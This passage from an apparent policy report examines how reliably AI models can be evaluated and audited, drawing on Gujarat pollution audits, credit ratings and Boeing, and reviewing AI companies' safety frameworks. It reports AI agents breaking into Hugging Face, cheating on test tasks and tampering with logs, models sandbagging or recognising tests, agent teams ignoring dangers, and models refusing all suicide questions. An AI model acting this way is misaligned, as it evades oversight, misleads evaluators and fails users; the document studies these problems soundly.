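The proposals for auditors, licensed verifiers and a standards body would all give some of the testing to someone new. Some people who test AI models professionally think that who runs the tests matters less than what the tests can show, since an honest examiner with a weak test can still reach the wrong answer. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from test results about any setting except the one tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student who studies evaluations, said that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems, and that evaluations are getting less accurate as systems grow more complex. Reuel also helped write the audit proposal by Brundage and colleagues, so people can doubt the tests without opposing audits.

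### From the test to real use

AI models do very well on biology tests. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI also raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time. In the AI group, 5.2% finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

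Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. The trial is therefore poor evidence that today's models are harmless in biology, but much better evidence that a model's high score on a written test does not show what a beginner can do with its help in a laboratory.

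In that case the written tests probably made the models look more dangerous than they were, but other tests can make a model look safer than it is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed use a single exchange with the model, whereas people who want harmful information often work up to it gradually. Anthropic warned in November 2026 that a model which handles the first message well may go wrong by the fifth, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. It added that a model could score well on a refusal test by declining every question about suicide, and so fail the people who most need help.

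Even a good test of a model may be weak evidence about the safety of a product built on it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other makes the model first ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies. The second hospital's system is presumably safer, but no test of the model alone could distinguish the two.

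### What a failed attempt proves

Breaking into a practice computer shows that a model can do it, but failing is much weaker evidence that it can't. A model that succeeds at some attack 3% of the time has a 54% chance of failing 20 attempts in a row, which might satisfy a tester with little time. A criminal who makes 200 attempts with the same model is almost certain to succeed at least once.

The model may also fail because it runs out of tokens, the small chunks of text it reads and writes, which testers usually limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised these limits for up to 12 models and let them submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, increasing the limit from one million to ten million tokens raised scores by 11.7 percentage points on average, although the gain varied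 widely. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, nearly doubling the usual maximum added only 0.3 points. It would be hard to predict which tests needed the higher limit.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at Britain's AI Security Institute, report results for ten models on 71 hacking tasks. All ten were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens, so even this large budget was too small to measure their full ability. Newer models generally got further with large budgets, so a test with a small, fixed budget will increasingly understate progress as models advance.

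A future model might also deliberately hide an ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that specialists looking for hidden underperformance classified only one of five models correctly, then two of five with more powerful methods.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave more carefully when it can tell that it is being tested, as drivers do when they can see a police car. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether records of AI conversations and computer work came from tests or from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than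 the same company's older models.

Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they notice unprompted or act on it. The evidence about behaviour is mixed. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and decreased when they added it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Both findings could be right, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Tests could also make a model look less safe than it is, if it misbehaves in a simulation because it can tell that nobody will get hurt.

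*A Calibrated Instrument* also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when they believe nobody is watching.

Making the examiner more independent does not fix this, since an auditor's test can look just as artificial as the company's, but giving the examiner more access to the model might. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates models, argues that outside evaluators need to see a model's inner workings for this reason. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal calculations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. However, the researchers knew what they had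 trained the model to do, and an auditor of a commercial model would not.

### Many agents at once

Companies increasingly use AI agents in teams. Reuel told NPR that each step from a model to a whole system, and then to many agents, adds new sources of variation, and she called the situation "a mess."

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. On average, the teams did better on the business goals but worse at following the developer's rules of behaviour. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked into why. In one task, agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for software that caught nearly every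 case and kept costs low. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose.

When one agent built the sepsis software alone, it leaned towards catching cases. When Srinivasan and colleagues gave the job to a team of nine agents, all running Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught fell by about 59 percentage points. With an older model, Sonnet 4.6, it fell by about one point. More capable models do not always make worse teams, since on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between one agent and a team of the five models. So neither a good result for one agent nor a team's good result on a different job predicts how a team will behave.

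The main problem was that each agent kept to its own part of the work and ignored, or explained away, dangers it would have dealt with if working alone. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Appointing one agent as safety lead, and having another write the safety requirements for the whole system, mostly did. This result is encouraging, but the developer has to test the team to learn that it needs fixing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents as the customer will use them and watching them over many rounds. That is a lot of work for one arrangement of agents, and a popular model will be used in thousands of different arrangements.

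### Would a certificate mislead people?

The AI Security Institute wrote in an early account of its work that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise cautions against relying on benchmarks alone when making policy. It cites a review of 445 papers on AI benchmarks, which found that only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader cannot tell whether one model is safer than another or scored better by chance.

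Sceptics worry that a certificate would hide the limits of the tests behind it. If one model in ten is dangerous, and the best available test catches a fifth of the dangerous ones and never flags a safe one, a pass lowers the chance of danger only from 10% to about 8%, even when the company and the verifier are honest. If a hospital drops a precaution because of the certificate, patients may be worse off than if nobody had tested the model.

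This doubt is a good argument against certifying a system as "safe", but it doesn't justify leaving evaluation to the companies, because they use the same kinds of tests and will release models based on the results anyway.

Defenders of outside scrutiny also point out that much of it does not require predicting what a model will do. Outsiders spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the July break-in, and METR reports that the agents had found a way to cheat on every task in the test within four hours. The investigators could establish this without knowing how the agents would behave next time. Compliance reviews likewise check what a company has already done. Apollo Research adds that an outsider can examine sensitive material and publish only the conclusion, so a company can prove a claim without revealing its secrets.

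Test results are still useful if the report states their limits plainly. Vishwarupe and colleagues want anyone making a claim to state whether the evidence comes from the model, its answers, longer interactions or actual use. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what an evaluation measured and what claims that supports. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, disclosed that it had only four business days to examine OpenAI's Astra before release, which lets readers discount its findings accordingly. But customers and politicians will mostly hear that a system passed, without the caveats in the report.

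Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, told NPR that evaluations are among the best available evidence about the safety of AI models. Despite his doubts, Mallen thinks evaluations have produced "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not cheat on tasks to pursue some long-term goal.

Testing can also improve with practice, especially if evaluators make predictions that can later be checked, which are much more useful than scores that nobody compares with anything. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI's researchers forecast how often new models would misbehave, then checked the forecasts against real use. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and also tested whether outside evaluators could apply the method using public data. Most of the analysis left out business customers and coding agents, so it covers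 ordinary chat better than the kind of work that went wrong in July.

### Which claims people can verify

Whether to trust a verified claim depends a great deal on what kind of claim it is.

| Claim | How well an examiner can verify it now | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "We ran every test that our safety framework requires." | Well | An auditor can compare the framework with the company's records and question staff |
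| "This model can break into a simulated company network." | Well | One success that others can repeat is enough |
| "This model gives beginners no meaningful help in making a virus." | Poorly | Written tests are a poor guide to laboratory work, and a laboratory trial takes months |
| "Our safeguards will stop attackers." | Poorly | Testers can count the attacks that failed, but not the ones they never thought of |
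| "This model will behave well when it believes nobody is watching." | Hardly at all | The model may recognise the test |
| "Thousands of agents running this model will be safe together." | Hardly at all | Testers can try only a few of the possible arrangements |

Even the easier claims depend on good records, and METR found that the agents in July had tried to tamper with logs.

Claims about rare disasters are especially hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million tasks, a tester needs about three million tasks without a failure. Software could run that many, but the tasks would have to resemble the model's real work, and the model would have to behave as it would in real use. Testing agents separately also cannot show that they are safe together. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe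 on every possible input when alone and still be unsafe in combination.

A company can sometimes avoid relying on a claim that nobody can verify. For example, it may be unable to show that a research model would behave well on the open internet, but an engineer can check that the test environment has no internet connection. Isolating the model works much less well once it is on sale, because customers will connect it to their own email, files and bank accounts.

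## Whether the examiner's interest changes the finding: evidence from other industries

Weak tests limit what any examiner can learn about an AI model, and an examiner who hopes for a particular answer can make the result even less reliable. To measure that effect, researchers need examiners with different interests to assess similar subjects, and a way to find out later who was right. These conditions are very hard to arrange in AI, but a few other industries have met both.

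### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India, set up yearly audits for plants that could cause serious pollution. An audit firm visited each plant in three seasons, measured what came out of its chimneys and drains, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The plant chose and paid the audit firm. The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed fresh certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

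These rules did not work well. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audits unreliable. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

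Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They picked about half of the plants at random for the new system and left the others to hire auditors as before. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
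- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare an auditor's reading with an independent one from the same chimney. For particulates, the fine dust in smoke, auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. The auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found 19% in that range. A reading slightly below the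 limit is convenient to invent because it passes without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firm reported more violations at plants assigned to it than at plants that had hired it, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors placed 39% of plants just under the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

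About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, that would be about 43 milligrams per litre, when the legal limit was 30. Several extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, and capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

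The dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because plants cleaned up when an honest report was likely to lead to punishment. The regulator threatened to close a plant, or had its power cut off, in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

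Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the plants in the new system when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant can secretly pay its assigned auditor if nobody re-checks the readings, and a reputation for leniency still brings auditors business if plants choose who audits them. The experiment therefore supports a shared fund for AI auditors only if someone also checks the auditors' work.

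Gujarat later adopted much of the new system. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the experimental version cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits. They warned that the effect could fade over time, for example if the engineers doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

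### Credit rating agencies

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made ratings easy to share, the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. An issuer wants a high rating because it makes borrowing cheaper. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) reports that in 2008 Standard & Poor's (S&P) quoted fees of up to 0.0425% of a bond's value for most transactions, with a minimum of $67,500. At that rate, a $1 billion bond could earn the agency $425,000.

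The two biggest rating agencies, Moody's and S&P, switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers at different times. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares their ratings of the same bonds. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The rise occurred only for bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, because the expected fees were higher or the issuer's credit was weaker.

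Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reinterprets the same change and concludes that agencies became relatively better and quicker at predicting defaults once issuers paid them. Access to information may be one reason, since Becker and Milbourn note that agencies take account of a company's private information only if the company pays for the rating. An AI developer may likewise be more forthcoming with an evaluator it hires than with one forced on it, so changing who pays could reduce bias but also leave the examiner knowing less.

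Duflo and colleagues cite two further comparisons that point towards bias. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the staff who monitored existing ratings of complex debt securities were more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued those ratings. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by issuers seemed to have more business at stake.

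#### What happened when a third agency grew

Many regulators hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch, which had long been a distant third behind Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could examine how Moody's and S&P behaved where Fitch had gained more market share.

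They found that the rivals' ratings rose as Fitch's market share did. A typical increase in Fitch's share went with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five, or one in nine after they allowed for lasting differences between companies. The ratings also became less informative about the risk of default. In one calculation, companies rated "speculative" were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated "investment grade" where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

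Becker and Milbourn think reputation is the most likely explanation. An agency loses some goodwill when it issues an honest low rating, but a reputation for accuracy brings it future business. A new rival reduces the future business the agency can expect, which weakens its incentive to be honest. The effect was larger for heavily indebted companies, which have the most to gain from a better rating.

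This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned Fitch to industries at random. Becker and Milbourn checked some other explanations and found that Fitch did not grow faster in industries where borrowing was booming. They also found that ordinary accounting figures predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was strong, so defaults had not become harder to foresee. Economists still dispute the finding. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined Fitch's growth and set out the opposing view that agencies will not sacrifice their reputations by inflating ratings.

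Studies of other kinds of ratings have found mixed results. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that, from 2000 to 2016, S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study finding that the arrival of a second agency made ratings of insurance companies more informative. Competition therefore does not always make examiners lenient, but we cannot rely on it to make them accurate in a scheme such as Hadfield and Clark's, where verifiers compete for developers' business.

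#### Mortgage securities

The agencies' worst failures involved securities built from home loans, and Becker and Milbourn did not study those securities. Moody's and S&P rated almost every American corporate bond whether or not the issuer paid, so a company gained little by shopping around. An issuer of mortgage securities, however, could prevent an agency from rating them by withholding the information the agency needed. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) explained that issuers wanted the top rating, AAA, because investors were often reluctant to buy anything lower.

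Moody's and S&P each rated more than 10,000 securities backed by home loans in 2006 and 2007, and by 2010 they had cut many AAA ratings to junk, according to a US Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The subcommittee blamed the agencies' pursuit of market share and pressure from investment banks. It also blamed a shortage of staff and inaccurate models, which an agency with no conflict of interest could also have used.

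The subcommittee also found that some buyers had reason to want generous ratings. Federal rules restricted certain financial institutions to investment-grade securities, so generous ratings gave them more to choose from. Similarly, a hospital or bank that needs a certified AI model to satisfy its own regulator might prefer a lenient verifier. That would be a reason to doubt that customers will insist on strict ones.

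### Boeing's own certifiers

Aviation is a case closer to self-assessment. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows some employees of aircraft manufacturers, called Authorized Representatives, to do certification work on its behalf. They are supposed to serve the FAA's interests, but the manufacturer pays their salaries. The FAA delegated more of this work over the years. By the time of the Boeing 737 MAX, according to Brundage and colleagues, Boeing was certifying 96% of the aircraft's parts itself.

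Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responding to a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Brundage and colleagues report that in internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA in certification said they had felt "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. They also report that managers concerned about the schedule often overruled technical experts who objected, and that an internal investigation described "an environment of mistrust". In 2020 Congress limited how far manufacturers could certify safety-critical systems themselves and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

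The Boeing case is good evidence that commercial pressure reaches examiners inside a company, even when they have a formal duty to a regulator. It is much weaker evidence of how often that pressure changed a finding, because there was no comparison group. FAA staff might have missed the same fault, because regulators who do not understand a design can end up approving whatever the manufacturer tells them, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

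Commercial aviation has an exceptional safety record even though regulators delegate much of the certification work to manufacturers. Airlines and manufacturers know that people will not fly if they think it is dangerous, and the industry has other protections, such as flight tests and compulsory accident reports. The staff who write dissents for OpenAI's safety reviews lack even the formal duty to a regulator that Boeing's certifiers had.

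### Whether inspection or reputation can make up for the conflict

American companies still choose and pay their financial auditors, which creates a conflict of interest, but a separate board now inspects the auditors' work. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. It also set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the model for the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it.

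Brundage and colleagues report that the board's inspectors have repeatedly criticised auditors for carelessness and for ticking boxes in ways that could miss serious problems. Inspection therefore did not cure poor auditing, but it may still have improved it, since inspectors who look hard will find faults even if audits are getting better, and the board has no inspections of its own from before 2002 for comparison. Brundage and colleagues also note that audits have a poor record of catching deliberate fraud, pointing to Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed long after the American reforms.

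Duflo and colleagues have some direct evidence from Gujarat, which they call tentative, that inspection helps even when the examined company pays. When their engineers began re-checking plants under the old system, auditors who had recently had a reading re-checked started reporting more accurately at those plants, although the plants still chose and paid them. The study of government ratings also found that pressure from regulators weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

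An examiner's concern for its reputation can help too. Becker and Milbourn cite research by Covitz and Harrison on Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002, which found that reputation outweighed the agencies' conflicts of interest. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But that premium did not prevent widespread false reporting, and Moody's and S&P went on to misjudge thousands of mortgage securities. Reputation works best when customers can soon tell a good examiner from a bad one, which plants' neighbours and bond investors could not do.

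### How far the cases carry over to AI

These cases make it likely that developers' power to choose and pay their examiners biases some AI evaluations, but they are a poor guide to the size of that bias. Gujarat's auditors often charged less than an honest audit cost, which gave them a reason to invent results. Evaluators that take no fee from the companies they examine, such as METR, have less reason to do so.

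The biggest difference is how easily anyone can discover a mistake. In Gujarat, an engineer could measure the same chimney about ten days later. Bond ratings take longer to check, but there are many of them. About 1% of the companies in Becker and Milbourn's data defaulted within three years, which gave them roughly 190 defaults to study among nearly 19,000 observations. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, which would also make it hard for governments to judge licensed verifiers.

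The lack of such a record also makes the Gujarat reforms harder to copy. Suppose a fund paid AI evaluators a bonus for accuracy and measured accuracy by whether a second evaluator agreed. If both used the same weak test, they would earn the bonus for making the same mistake. An evaluator who correctly reported a danger that the other had missed would lose the bonus.

Re-checks would work better for claims that examiners can already verify well, such as a successful attack that a second team can repeat. A bonus could reward evaluators for finding faults that others can reproduce, but it would also give them a reason to report trivial ones. For claims about how a model behaves when it believes nobody is watching, there is no equivalent yet of returning to the chimney to repeat the measurement.

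Random assignment is also harder with so few examiners. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Frontier AI has a handful of specialist evaluators, and they concentrate on different dangers. SecureBio, for example, focuses on biology, and Apollo Research on deception. A random draw for any one danger might have only one or two qualified candidates. A newly assigned evaluator would also need time to learn how the developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better in complex fields.

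An AI developer can refuse to let an evaluator see its next model, whereas a plant in Gujarat could not easily hide its chimney from an auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that would put their future access at risk. Paying evaluators from a central fund, as Gujarat did with its auditors, would not remove that pressure.

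## How companies' own assessments have held up

AI companies' record of self-assessment is short and hard to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders have done little to assess whether developers follow their safety frameworks, because most frameworks are new, public information is scarce and no standard audit exists. The limited evidence concerns three kinds of failure: a company can skip an assessment it promised, carry it out and ignore the result, or carry it out properly and still get the wrong answer.

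### Whether companies kept their promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks. By November 2025 eight of them had not, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, the average was 53%, and the lowest score was 13%. Only five companies got credit for reporting safety evaluations. Companies did especially badly on protecting their models' weights from theft, averaging 17% in an earlier version of the study.

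These scores depend on what each company had made public, so a company with excellent security that it never described would score poorly. The 16 companies included firms such as Adobe and Palantir, which are not frontier developers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum tended to score higher, so the average probably understates the record of the leading developers.

A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by changing it first. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Of the meaningful changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Counting the 173 new commitments as changes too lowers that share to slightly under half.

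Most developers published a changelog, blog post or other account of their revisions. These accounts left out 64% of the meaningful changes, or 30% if a vague reference to the right topic counts as a mention. By the stricter standard, they missed 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The company replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anyone who reads only the latest version of a weakened framework will judge the company against the lower standard. The exact percentages are uncertain because AI models did much of the classifying for the study and no person other than Zhu checked it.

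Sometimes outsiders cannot tell whether a company ran a test. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher, describes several cases from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks whether AI companies keep to their safety policies. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

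When the Midas Project asked Google about new evaluations for the Deep Think update, Google replied that the older model's evaluations still applied. It later said that it had also run further tests and that these confirmed the update was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. Google may have done all the testing it promised, but the public cannot tell because the company kept the tests to itself.

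### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on a much wider range of practices. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public information up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

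| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

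The leading companies got only a C+ for risk assessment in the Index. None of the nine companies had run an uplift study with human participants on the flagship model that the Index examined. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and developers paid some of the outside testers. Only OpenAI disclosed the timing of its outside testing relative to internal use, and it reported that the testing finished only after employees had been using the model widely for some time.

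The last of these findings looked more important a few weeks later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The institute had also ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, because the company tested for more dangers and used more outside testers than its rivals, but this broader testing did not ensure that the tests were contained.

The institute cannot check whether companies' statements are true, and it concedes that poor practice is hard to tell apart from poor disclosure. Its own views also affect some of the grades. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Refusing to sign is not evidence of how well a company tests its models, though the indicator belongs to the information-sharing area and does not affect the risk assessment grades. One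 of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel had publicly criticised OpenAI a few months earlier. The Index is therefore more useful for its specific findings, which readers can check against the published evidence, than for small differences in grade, such as between a C and a C+.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Encode's criticism concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, and it had passed all three of the company's tests for that level. OpenAI was not certain that the model had High-level cybersecurity abilities, but could not rule them out.

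OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment when the company uses a model rated High in cybersecurity internally on a large scale. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its overseers or sabotages their work. The requirement has no stated exceptions. However, the next column of the same table describes the risk in terms of a model that could get round OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

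In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use was not adequate for the safeguards report that its framework requires. The software reviewed the model's activity only after the fact, so it could not prevent harm. OpenAI argued that it did not need the safeguards, saying that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the requirement to cover only models that also had long-range autonomy.

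The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. Doing so could violate California's SB 53, which has required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January 2026. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The two sides disagreed first about what the framework meant. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, did not find it ambiguous, and neither did Steven Adler or Zvi Mowshowitz. The framework gives them some support. Its separate entry for long-range autonomy already suggests a report on misalignment safeguards for models rated High in any tracked area, so the cybersecurity rule would add little if it applied only to models with long-range autonomy. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary that predates the dispute, interpreted the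 rule as the Midas Project did and then added "probably", so at least one careful reader already had doubts.

OpenAI and the Midas Project also disagreed about whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this, and relied instead on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that the company's previous, weaker model already led the rankings for completing tasks on its own. The system card also includes a finding that is awkward for OpenAI. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours.

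This does not prove that the model met OpenAI's definition, which requires it to carry out something like an entire cyberattack without human direction, tricking people where necessary. But OpenAI handled uncertainty inconsistently. It assumed the model had dangerous hacking abilities because it could not rule them out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not measure this well.

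Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the matter before the release. OpenAI's leadership has the final say under the framework, so the company that wrote the rule also interpreted it. California's attorney general enforces SB 53 but would not say whether the office was investigating. An auditor could have given an opinion, but the framework did not require OpenAI to accept it. OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by rewriting the sentence before the release, because SB 53 lets companies change their frameworks if they publish a justification within 30 days.

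The argument resumed after the July break-in, when OpenAI's agents worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. He and others thought the models had reached the "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. OpenAI did not respond to specific questions about this, according to Nolan's July 2026 article in Fortune. Johnston accepted that the definition of "Critical" left room for dispute. One way to reach that level is to find security flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were serious enough.

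### Whether companies acted on the results

The Midas Project's clearest example of a company ignoring a result involves xAI. In August 2025 xAI published a framework with an unusually precise rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the rule did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model may be a greater danger when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. One such score proves nothing, although a cluster of readings just under a limit in Gujarat was a sign that auditors were inventing them.

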